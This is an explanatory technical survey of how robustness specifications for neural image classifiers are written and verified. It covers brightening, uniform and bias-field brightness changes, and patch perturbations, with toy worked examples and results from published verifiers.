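# Patch, L0, geometric and brightening perturbations as verification specifications for image classifiers

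## What a robustness specification for an image classifier says

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which can return the wrong label after a change to the image that a person would hardly notice. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, since even a small image has far too many slightly changed versions to try. Neural network verification aims to rule them out by proof. Its tools, called verifiers, take a network, an image and an exact statement of which changes are allowed, and try to prove that the label stays correct under all of them.

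That statement is the specification, and a person has to write it. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verification is limited to narrower properties that people can define. He is one of the researchers who think that specifying is harder than verifying.

Most published work specifies one kind of change, in which every pixel may change slightly in value. There is also published work on four other kinds. A patch perturbation lets an attacker repaint one small square anywhere in the image, as when a sticker covers part of a road sign. An L0 perturbation lets the attacker change a few pixels to any value, and the pixels need not be adjacent. Geometric perturbations rotate, shift, scale or shear the image and recompute the pixel values by interpolation. Brightening lets pixels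 that are already bright get brighter, up to white. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, evaluated these four side by side, with rotation as the geometric case. Each of the four is a perturbation class, meaning a family of image changes of one kind with a size parameter, such as the side of the patch or the largest angle of rotation.

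### Scores, margins and the two parts of a specification

A network receives a greyscale image as a list x of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network is a function f that maps x to one score per label, and it predicts the label with the highest score.

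Suppose the correct label is y. For every rival label r, the margin is the difference

f(x)_y − f(x)_r

between the correct label's score and the rival's. If the margin is positive for every rival, the network predicts y. If it drops to zero or below for even one rival, that rival has caught up.

A robustness specification consists of a perturbation set, which contains all the images that a perturbation class of a given size can produce from one original image, and the condition that the margin against every rival stays positive for every image in that set. Albarghouthi writes these as a precondition and a postcondition, as computer scientists have long done when specifying ordinary programs. In *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2023) state the specification as an optimisation problem in which the margin is minimised over the perturbation set, once for each rival. With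 ten labels there are nine minimisations, and the specification holds if all nine minima are positive. An image in the set with a margin of zero or less against any rival is a counterexample.

Albarghouthi's example requires the changed image to get the same label as the original, whereas Li et al. require it to get the true label. The two conditions are equivalent when the network classifies the original correctly. When the network misclassifies the original, the true-label condition is false because the original belongs to its own perturbation set. The same-label condition may still hold, but it then proves only that the network gives every image in the set the same wrong label.

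### The L-infinity ball and a nine-pixel example

The usual reference case is the L-infinity ball of radius ε, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, with all values kept between 0 and 1. This set is a box, because each pixel varies within its own interval independently of the others. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes it as two images, one with every pixel at its darkest permitted value and one with every pixel at its lightest, together with every image in between. The paper also shows that checking the images one by one is impractical, since the set would contain 2⁷⁸⁴ images even if each MNIST pixel could take only two values.

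A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take a 3×3 image of a vertical stroke, a crude digit 1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose the only rival label is 0 and the margin is linear. Each pixel in the middle column has weight +1, each pixel in the side columns has weight −0.5, and the constant term is 0.5. The middle column sums to 2.6 and the six side pixels sum to 0.6, so the margin is 2.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.8.

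Under an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.1, the worst attack darkens all three middle pixels by 0.1 and lightens all six side pixels by 0.1. Darkening the middle column reduces the margin by 0.3, and lightening the side columns reduces it by another 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. The worst margin is 2.2, which is positive, so the specification holds.

With ε = 0.5, the same changes each reduce the margin by 1.5, so the worst margin is −0.2. The specification fails, and one counterexample has a middle column of 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 between side columns at 0.6. As long as no pixel is clipped at 0 or 1, the worst margin is 2.8 − 6ε, so this classifier is robust at this image for ε up to just under 0.467.

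The L-infinity ball is poorly suited to the other perturbation classes, however. Changing one side pixel from 0.1 to 1 (white) lowers the margin only to 2.35, but the resulting image lies outside every L-infinity ball with ε below 0.9. A ball with ε = 0.9 also contains images that look nothing like a stroke. A specification for one repainted pixel therefore needs its own set of images.

### Soundness and completeness

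A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when the specification is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not verified" is sound. A sound verifier's practical value therefore depends on how many true specifications it proves.

An incomplete verifier may return "not verified" because a counterexample exists or because its estimate of the margin was too low, and the result does not show which. A complete verifier removes this ambiguity but requires more computation.

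Verification is easy in the nine-pixel example because the margin is linear, so its minimum over a box is at a corner that is easy to identify. Real networks are nonlinear because they alternate affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus constants, with activation functions. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The kink at 0, repeated across thousands of neurons, makes exact verification NP-complete. Approximation is also limited. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

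### Bounding a network from its inputs to its scores

Most verifiers start with bound propagation. They use the input set to compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron in the first layer, then use each layer's bounds to compute the next, ending with bounds on the margins. If the lower bound of every margin is positive, the specification holds.

The simplest bounds are intervals. The upper bound of a weighted sum is the constant plus the sum of each positive weight times its input's upper bound and each negative weight times its input's lower bound. The lower bound uses the opposite input bound for each weight. A ReLU replaces any negative bound with 0. The figure of 2.2 above came from applying this method to a one-layer network.

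The intervals get loose with more layers. In a network fragment that Singh and colleagues work through by hand, two inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a + b and another computes a − b, so both results lie in [−2, 2]. Each goes through a ReLU, giving a value in [0, 2], and the next neuron adds the two values. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for the sum, but its true maximum is 2. The two values can't both be 2, because a + b reaches 2 only when b = 1, and a − b reaches 2 only when b = −1. The intervals don't record how the values depend on b, so the bound allows both to be 2 at once.

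Interval bounds remain popular because computing them takes little more work than running the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) also trained networks to suit these bounds. They concede that the bounds can be quite weak for a general network, but with a suitable loss and training schedule, the network adapted until the bounds were tight. How loose a method's bounds are therefore depends partly on the network being verified.

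Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence that intervals throw away. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so that later layers can still refer back to earlier values. Take a ReLU with input x in [−2, 2] and output y. The highest line one needs runs from the point (−2, 0) to the point (2, 2), and that line is 0.5x + 1. For a lower line, 0 will do. Hence

0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 1.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at x = 0, where it equals 1 and the true output is 0. The lower line has its largest error at x = 2, where it equals 0 instead of 2. For a general interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). If the interval does not straddle 0, there is no error, because the ReLU is either 0 or x over the whole interval.

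In the fragment, the two upper lines add up to 0.5(a + b) + 1 + 0.5(a − b) + 1 = a + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the 4 from intervals but still above the true maximum of 2. DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, works this way, as does a similar method called CROWN. Both keep only one lower line per ReLU. The outputs satisfy two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but carrying both through every layer could make the number of constraints grow rapidly, so DeepPoly uses whichever line encloses the smaller area with the upper line.

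Zonotopes are an older way to track dependence. A zonotope represents every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so two neurons that both depend on b share the same unknown for it. DeepZ, the verifier in the evaluation by Ugare and colleagues, propagates zonotopes. It must enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines, which in the example above are 0.5x and 0.5x + 1. The lower line allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ can lose a lot of precision on larger perturbations.

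### Closing the remaining gap

We can replace the fragment's approximate bound of 3 with an exact one by considering whether each ReLU is on or off. If both are on, the sum is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a. If only one is on, the sum is a + b or a − b, and if both are off, it is 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the exact bound is 2.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier first computes bounds that are quick to compute. If they are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each again. It stops when every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU whose input interval straddles 0, which is why the running time can be exponential. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is exact but usually slow, represents the on/off choice for each such ReLU with a variable that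 must be 0 or 1, and passes the whole network to a general-purpose solver as a list of linear constraints.

The size of network that a verifier can handle depends heavily on how the network was trained. After the field's 2022 annual competition, Li and colleagues wrote that complete verifiers could handle around 100,000 neurons in networks trained with verification in mind, and around 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers in other networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for robustness properties.

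The leading tools combine these methods. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth, rely on zonotopes.

The competition's file format states the specification in reverse. The file describes a counterexample, which is an image in the box for which some rival label outscores the correct label. If a verifier shows that no such image exists, the robustness specification holds. Each test instance has a timeout, and a verifier that runs out of time scores nothing. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

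Most soundness arguments for verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks compute with rounded numbers, so a sound verifier's result can fail to hold for the deployed network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but decreases in places when evaluated in 32-bit precision. Li and colleagues cite two groups who exploited rounding errors to get wrong results from verifiers that were complete in theory. DeepPoly and PyRAT both account for rounding, but many tools do not, and a margin bound that is positive only in the seventh decimal place should not be taken as proof of robustness.

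### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

A specification concerns one image, so to evaluate a whole classifier, researchers run the verifier on many test images and report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network's classification is correct and the verifier proves the specification.

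Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier proves robustness for 60 of those. Clean accuracy is 95% and certified accuracy is 60%. The other 35 correctly classified images may still be robust. If an attack (a search for counterexamples) breaks 20 of them, 15 remain undecided, so the network is correct and robust on between 60% and 75% of the images. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they use the same perturbation set. Even then, a difference may come from the verifier, since a tighter verifier or a longer timeout can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network.

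## Specifying brightening and other changes of brightness

Brightening is the easiest of the four classes to specify. Its perturbation set is a box, so any verifier that accepts an L-infinity ball accepts it too. But researchers use "brightness" for several different sets of images, and a proof for one set may establish nothing about another. The table gives the main sets for a greyscale image with pixel values x_i between 0 and 1.

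| Specification | New value of pixel i | Free parameters | Clipping to the range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | anything from x_i to 1 if x_i ≥ 1 − δ, otherwise x_i | one per bright pixel | never needed |
| Uniform shift | x_i + b | 1 | needed at both ends |
| Contrast | c · x_i | 1 | needed when c exceeds 1 |
| Bias field (third order, multiplicative) | x_i times a polynomial in the pixel's row and column | 16 | needed where the polynomial exceeds 1 |

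### Brightening as a one-sided box

In 2018, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, used brightening to evaluate a verifier of the same name. The size parameter is a number δ between 0 and 1. A pixel whose value is at least 1 − δ may take any value from its present one up to 1, and every other pixel stays as it is:

S(x, δ) = { x′ : for every i, either 1 − δ ≤ x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 or x′_i = x_i }.

Their example is a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) with δ = 0.2. The threshold is 0.8, so the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. The lower bounds given to a verifier are the pixel values of the original image. The upper bounds are the same values, with every value at or above the threshold replaced by 1. No pixel can leave the valid range, so clipping is unnecessary.

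The set contains more images than the attack that inspired it, which comes from a testing tool called DeepXplore. The attack turns every pixel above the threshold white, so it gives a single image for each δ. Gehr and colleagues let each of these pixels brighten independently, which gives a box of images with the attack's image at one corner. The specification therefore also covers images in which only a part gets brighter, for instance because the rest is in shadow.

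The size of the box depends on the image. In Gehr and colleagues' example of a handwritten 8, δ = 0.085 lets 84 of the 784 pixels vary, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images with 64-bit pixel values. In a digit drawn in faint pencil, with no pixel as bright as 0.915, no pixel could change at the same δ. The perturbation set would contain only the original image, and "verified" would mean only that the network classifies that image correctly. Pixels already at 1 count as bright but cannot get brighter, so they do not enlarge the set either. Published results for this specification should therefore give the number of pixels that can change, along with δ.

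The set also grows in jumps as δ increases, as the nine-pixel stroke from the previous section shows. With δ = 0.15 the threshold is 0.85, and only the top and bottom pixels of the stroke, both at 0.9, may rise. Their weights are positive, so brightening them raises the margin, and the worst image in the set is the original, with a margin of 2.8. The original remains the worst case for every δ below 0.9. At δ = 0.9 the threshold reaches 0.1, and all six side pixels can rise to white. So with δ = 0.95, the worst attack turns the side columns white and leaves the stroke unchanged. This lowers the margin by 6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.7, to 0.1.

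The toy classifier is thus robust to brightening at every δ, although it fails under an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.5. A robustness proof for the L-infinity ball of radius δ does cover brightening, because a free pixel can rise by at most δ, so the brightening set lies inside that ball.

The definition applies to each input value separately, and a colour pixel has three. If a pixel's red value is above the threshold and its green and blue values are below it, the specification lets the pixel get redder but not lighter overall, which most people would not call brightening.

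### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 specifications per dataset for each network. They tested one convolutional network for each dataset and seven fully connected networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, whereas each neuron in a fully connected network takes input from the entire previous layer. AI2 can propagate intervals, zonotopes, or a set of up to N zonotopes whose union encloses the possible values.

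On the convolutional MNIST network, intervals verified none of the ten images for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes verified eight at both 0.025 and 0.045. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, which has nine layers of 200 neurons, intervals verified 11 of the 60 specifications and zonotopes verified 43. Both methods start from the same set, since a box is also a zonotope, so all of the difference arises inside the network. The gap was smaller on the CIFAR-10 networks. Intervals verified 25 specifications and zonotopes 35 on the fully connected network of the same size, and the two methods did not differ on the convolutional network for the two largest values of δ.

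The AI2 paper also compares AI2 with Reluplex, a complete verifier, on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per specification. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same specifications. On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 specifications and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. (The 45 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 64 zonotopes proved more than a single one at each of the four largest values of δ, which would imply at least 47.) However, Reluplex found counterexamples to some specifications on the largest network, so AI2's failures there are partly due to false specifications, not only loose bounds.

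These results showed that a sound verifier could handle convolutional networks with tens of thousands of neurons, which was new at the time. They are a weak measure of how robust the networks are. Each dataset contributed ten images, so a single image changes the result by ten percentage points. The same δ also gives each image a box of a different size.

### One shift for the whole image

A longer camera exposure also changes the dark pixels. The simplest model of a change in exposure adds the same number b, between −β and β, to every pixel. The brightening set usually excludes such a shift, because any upward shift changes pixels below the threshold, which brightening holds fixed, and the set never includes a downward shift. A network proven robust to brightening at δ = 0.085 may therefore still fail when the whole image gets slightly lighter.

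When every pixel in the toy classifier's input shifts by the same amount b, with b between −0.1 and 0.1, the three middle pixels contribute +3b to the margin and the six side pixels contribute −3b, so the margin is 2.8 for every b. The smallest box that contains all the shifted images is the L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1, and its worst margin is 2.2. This is 0.6 lower because the box also contains images in which the stroke darkens while the background lightens, which no uniform shift can produce.

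To avoid this loss, the verifier has to work with b itself. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes the usual construction, which adds a layer in front of the network. This layer takes the original pixels and one extra neuron b as inputs, and adds b to each pixel. The input set fixes the pixels at their exact values and restricts b to the interval [−β, β]. The result is an ordinary network with a box as its input set, so existing verifiers can handle it.

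The extra layer helps only if the verifier tracks how later values depend on b. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) prove in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* that, for any network, interval bounds for a uniform shift of up to λ are identical to those for the L-infinity ball of radius λ. This is because interval bounds don't record that all pixels share one b. In the toy case, they give each pixel its own interval of width 0.2 after the first layer, whereas zonotopes and linear relaxation keep b as a shared unknown and return the exact 2.8.

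Clipping complicates matters. In the toy image no pixel goes below 0 or above 1 as long as the shift is at most 0.1 in either direction. At b = 0.5, though, all three middle pixels stop at 1 while the side pixels go to 0.6, and the margin is 3 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.7. An encoding without clipping would still give 2.8, for an "image" with pixel values of 1.4. MNIST digits have a black background, so any downward shift runs into the limit at once. Henriksen and Lomuscio build the clipping into the network with two ReLUs per pixel:

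clip(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

This encoding is exact, but when a pixel may or may not reach a limit, the verifier has to relax or split the added ReLU, which makes the bounds somewhat looser or requires more computation.

### Trying every shift

Because a brightness shift has only one parameter, a verifier can run the network on every image the shift can produce instead of bounding the network's outputs. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) does this with a tool called VeriVis. Stored images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so shifts of 3.2 and 3.4 give the same image after rounding. Between −100 and 100, only the 200 non-zero whole-number shifts need to be tried.

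Contrast takes more computation to check than brightness. Each pixel value x_i is multiplied by c, and the rounded image changes whenever one of these products crosses a rounding boundary. There are at most 256 × 256 combinations of old and new pixel value, which limits how many values of c need checking. For c between 0.5 and 2, Pei and colleagues needed at most 32,512. On VGG-19, a large classifier of everyday photographs, a brightness check took 5 seconds per image and a contrast check took 225 seconds.

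Enumeration is sound and complete for these images. It needs no access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also test commercial image-recognition services. Because it runs the real network, it also checks the effects of rounding errors inside the network. But it cannot replace AI2 on AI2's own specification. Even if each of the 84 free pixels in the handwritten 8 had only two permitted values, there would be about 2 × 10²⁵ images to check.

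Across six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an average of between 22 and 43 of the 200 shifts changed an image's predicted label. In the case that Pei and colleagues plotted, the failures followed no obvious pattern along the range of shifts, so a tester who tries only the darkest and lightest versions can miss failures in between.

Two of the paper's headline figures are easy to misread. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search, but one violation is enough to refute a specification, so the ratio does not measure how many images the search would have wrongly passed. VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average, but that figure matches the mean of four results for a single network under two smoothing-like filters, a blur and reflection, none of which is a brightness change.

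### Lighting that varies across the image

Real lighting is rarely uniform. A lamp to one side of a scene, for example, brightens that side more. Magnetic resonance scanners produce a similar effect, which radiologists' software has long modelled as a bias field, a smooth pattern that multiplies the true intensities. DiSanto and Aghdam argue in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* that perturbing each pixel independently has very little direct application to medical images, and a bias field is one of the obvious replacements.

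*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), by Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio, turned this model into a specification. For an image with n rows and m columns, the third-order version is

x′_ij = x_ij · Σ a_tg (i/n)^t (j/m)^g, with t and g each running from 0 to 3.

There are 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients a_tg. Setting a_00 = 1 and the others to 0 gives the original image. A second polynomial, added instead of multiplied, would have another 16 coefficients. If we keep only the constant terms, the multiplicative field gives the contrast change c · x_i and the additive field gives the uniform shift.

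For a fixed image, the formula is linear in the coefficients, so one layer in front of the network can compute x′ from the 16 coefficients. The verifier's input set is then a box in 16 dimensions. The weights of that layer contain the image, so each image needs its own augmented network. The same restriction applies to contrast, because a verifier that handles only linear operations cannot multiply an unknown factor by an unknown pixel.

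In the usual setting, a_00 lies within ε of 1 and each of the other 15 coefficients lies within ε/15 of 0. The powers of i/n and j/m are all close to 0 at the pixel in the first row and column and reach 1 in the opposite corner. The multiplier therefore ranges over roughly 1 ± ε in the first corner and 1 ± 2ε in the opposite one, so turning the image upside down would give a different specification. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a CIFAR-10 benchmark with ε = 0.06, which allows changes of about 6% in the first corner and 12% in the opposite one.

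With 16 inputs instead of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is practical to use branch and bound on the inputs instead of the ReLUs. The verifier halves the range of one coefficient and bounds each half separately. With this and other additions, the 2021 tool, VeriNetBF, could analyse networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs, including some trained on ImageNet and on MRI scans. The competition benchmark was smaller, with 45,000 nodes and five minutes per image.

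Henriksen and Lomuscio later measured certified accuracy on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 82.9% after ordinary training. Its certified accuracy was 65.7% at the smallest radius, 5.7% at ten times that radius and zero at twenty times. At that last radius their bounds proved no image robust, though some may have been. They list the radii as 1 to 40, presumably in hundredths, because a multiplier of 1 ± 40 would make no sense.

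Henriksen and Lomuscio then trained the network for this specification in two ways. At the largest radius, training with interval bounds in the intermediate layers gave 35.2% certified and 46.3% clean accuracy, while training with bounds that track the coefficients gave 62.9% certified and 76.6% clean accuracy. They certified both networks with the same, tighter method, so the difference comes from the networks, not the certification method.

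## Specifying and verifying robustness to patches

A patch, such as a sticker, affects only one small region of an image but may show anything there, whereas a change in lighting affects most of the image a little. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) consider patches more realistic than small changes to every pixel, because someone who tampers with an object in front of a camera controls only the pixels that show the object.

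### One box for each position

If the position of the patch is known, the perturbation set is a box. Each pixel under the patch ranges from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its original value. But the attacker chooses the position, so the full set is a union of boxes, one for each place where the patch fits. For an n × n patch on an m × m image, the number of boxes is

(m − n + 1)².

A 5×5 patch has 24² = 576 positions on a 28×28 MNIST image and 28² = 784 on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. A 2×2 patch has 729 and 961, respectively. The count rises quickly with resolution. On a 299×299 photograph, a 42×42 patch covers 2% of the image and has 66,564 positions.

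On the nine-pixel stroke from the first section, a 2×2 patch has four positions. In the top left corner it covers two pixels of the stroke, with values 0.9 and 0.8, and two side pixels. The worst attack paints the stroke pixels black, which lowers the margin by 1.7, and the side pixels white, which lowers it by another 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The original margin was 2.8, so 0.2 remains. The other three positions also cover the centre pixel, one end of the stroke and two side pixels, and leave the same margin of 0.2, so the specification narrowly holds.

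The verifier has to treat the four boxes separately. In the smallest box that contains all four, all nine pixels can take any value, and the worst margin is −2.5. That margin occurs for a black stroke between white columns, which no 2×2 patch can produce.

A large patch may leave some of the pixels under it unchanged, so its perturbation set contains those of smaller patches. A proof for 5×5 patches therefore also covers 2×2 patches and any other shape that fits inside a 5×5 square.

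### Choices that change the specification

Two classifiers that are both "robust to patches" may have passed very different tests. The toy classifier shows how much the details matter:

| Patch on the nine-pixel image | Worst margin |
|---|---|
| One 2×2 square, each value within 0.1 of the original | 2.5 |
| One 2×2 square, a single colour throughout | 1.2 |
| One 2×2 square, any values | 0.2 |
| One L-shaped patch of four pixels, any values | −0.25 |
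| Two 2×2 squares, any values | −1.6 |

The L-shaped patch has as many pixels as the square, but it can cover the whole stroke and one side pixel, which is enough to cause a misclassification. Adding a second patch also creates many more cases to enumerate. Two 5×5 patches on an MNIST image can occupy 576 × 575 / 2 = 165,600 pairs of different positions.

The guarantee also depends on where the patch may be placed. Some specifications allow patches only in the corners of the image, and others only on the squares of a fixed grid. A grid of 2×2 squares on an MNIST image has 196 squares, about a quarter of the 729 possible positions of a 2×2 patch. A proof for the grid does not cover a patch that overlaps more than one square.

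### Checking every position with interval bounds

Any verifier that accepts a box can verify a patch specification by checking each patch position in turn. Chiang and colleagues do this with interval bounds. For each rival label, they take the lowest margin bound over all positions. If all these lowest bounds are positive, no patch of that size can change the label.

Chiang and colleagues turned to proof after breaking two defences that try to find and suppress patches before the image reaches the classifier. On ImageNet photographs with a 42×42 patch in a corner, a standard attack left one defended classifier with 78% accuracy. When they adapted the attack to account for the defence, accuracy fell to 14%. With the other defence, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%.

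Chiang and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds, as Gowal and colleagues had done for L-infinity perturbations. The training loss uses the lowest margin bounds over all patch positions, so each training step needs hundreds of interval passes per image. To reduce this computation, they tried training on ten random positions per image. They also tried using a second network to predict the margin bound for every position and label, then select a position for each label where the bound is likely to be low. With either shortcut, the final certification still checks every position.

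The table gives averages over three small networks. Clean accuracy is for the networks trained on all positions.

| Dataset and patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, trained on all positions | Ten random positions | Ten chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
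| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 18.8% |

(The paper's main comparison gives slightly higher certified accuracies, such as 62.0% for 5×5 patches on MNIST. Its caption calls them averages over three networks, but they match the appendix's results for individual ones.)

Training on all positions gives the best result for a given network but takes far longer. For 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, it took 56.4 GPU-hours, compared with 0.8 for random positions and 3.7 for chosen ones. Training on only 20 positions at a time made it possible to use a larger network, which reached 51.9% certified accuracy for 2×2 patches and 30.3% for 5×5 patches. Training that network on all positions would have taken about 15 days.

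Making these networks certifiable lowers their clean accuracy. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues report 66.5% clean accuracy and 0.4% accuracy under attack for undefended networks, compared with 33.9% clean, 29.1% under attack and 24.9% certified for a certified defence. The attack figures are approximate because they come from 400 images, but they suggest that a tighter verifier could add only about four points to certified accuracy, and that most of the missing accuracy is due to the network itself.

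Chiang and colleagues doubt that the current method would scale to ImageNet. One way to reduce the computation is to reuse parts of the proof for one patch position when verifying others. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that this makes patch verification up to two to three times faster. Another way is to design the classifier's architecture so that certifying it against patches takes little computation.

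### Patches of other shapes

Real stickers are not always square, and a proof for square patches does not cover a shape that does not fit inside the square. To test whether robustness carries over to other shapes, Chiang and colleagues reran the verifier on their largest networks, which were trained on square patches, using shapes with the same number of pixels (slightly more for some rectangles).

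With 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares and between 25.1% and 30.7% for rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms. On MNIST it was 59.7% for squares, 55.2% for parallelograms, 53.6% for diamonds and 50.9% for rectangles, but only 32.4% for straight lines. A 25-pixel line reaches almost all the way across an MNIST image, so it can cut through a digit that a 5×5 square would only partly cover. Chiang and colleagues call the transfer to other shapes surprisingly good, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and for tiny patches, but establishing robustness to strips of tape still requires verifying lines separately.

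### Patches that lie between pixels

The edge of a real sticker rarely lines up with the camera's pixels. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, therefore let the patch, which they call an occlusion, lie at any real-valued position. If it covers a share s of a pixel with value x, the new value is

x′ = x − s(x − c),

where c is the colour of the patch at that point. In their example, a black one-pixel patch lies halfway between pixels with values 0.6 and 0.72, and reduces them to 0.3 and 0.36.

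Guo and colleagues verify robustness to uniform patches, which have one fixed colour, and multiform patches, which change each covered pixel independently by up to ε. The largest ε in their experiments is 0.4. Both kinds are weaker than the patch in Chiang and colleagues' specification, where each covered pixel can take any value.

As with brightness shifts, extra layers in front of the network encode the perturbation. These layers take as input the position and size of the patch and, for a multiform patch, the changes in colour. The first two layers compute how much of each row and each column the patch covers. The third combines these into the share of each pixel that the patch covers, and the fourth uses that share to mix the original pixel with the patch. Guo and colleagues pass the combined network to Marabou, a complete verifier. They also split the range of positions into smaller intervals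 and check the most likely rival labels first, so that the search can stop early if it finds a counterexample.

This encoding can understate how much of a pixel the patch covers when the patch is at a fractional position. The covered share is the row share times the column share, but a ReLU network cannot multiply two unknowns. Guo and colleagues instead add the two shares and subtract 1, setting negative results to 0. A one-pixel patch centred between four pixels covers a quarter of each, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the patch changes none of them.

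For multiform patches, they define the change to a pixel as the covered share times the colour change, but their implementation replaces this product in the same way. A half-covered pixel with a colour change of 0.1 should change by 0.05, but the implementation leaves it unchanged. The two versions agree at whole-pixel positions, but between pixels a "verified" result for a multiform patch covers less than the definition does.

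Guo and colleagues tested fully connected networks with up to 1,300 ReLUs. On an MNIST network with 600 ReLUs, 28 of 30 images were robust to 2×2 multiform patches with ε = 0.05, but only 8 were robust to 5×5 patches with ε = 0.4. For a network with 343 ReLUs that classifies German traffic signs, the corresponding counts were 13 and 2 of 21 images. Proving that an image was robust took between two and six minutes on average for the MNIST network. For uniform patches, the extra layers made verification up to 30 times faster than encoding the problem directly.

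The paper also states that verification is NP-complete even for uniform patches. It argues that the problem is hard because it is an instance of a more general problem known to be NP-complete. This doesn't prove hardness, because special cases of a hard problem can be easy. Verification is easy for a uniform patch at whole-pixel positions because each position gives exactly one image. For a 5×5 patch on MNIST, this means running the network 576 times.

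### One relaxation for all positions

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues replace enumeration with a single optimisation problem in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026). They divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker change k of the groups. Within each group, the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) may be at most ε.

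An exact version of this problem needs a yes/no variable for each group. The Group-Lasso relaxation removes these variables and requires only that

Σ_g ‖x_g − x*_g‖₂ ≤ kε,

where x*_g stands for the original pixels of group g and x_g for the changed ones. It is easy to prove that the relaxed set contains every permitted attack. An attack changes at most k groups, each of these adds at most ε to the sum, and the unchanged groups add nothing. If the network is robust on the relaxed set, it is therefore robust to the attacks as well.

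For k = 1, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the relaxed set is the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images, because every image in it is a weighted average of the original and images with one changed group. For larger k the relaxed set is looser, since it includes images in which a single group changes by the full kε.

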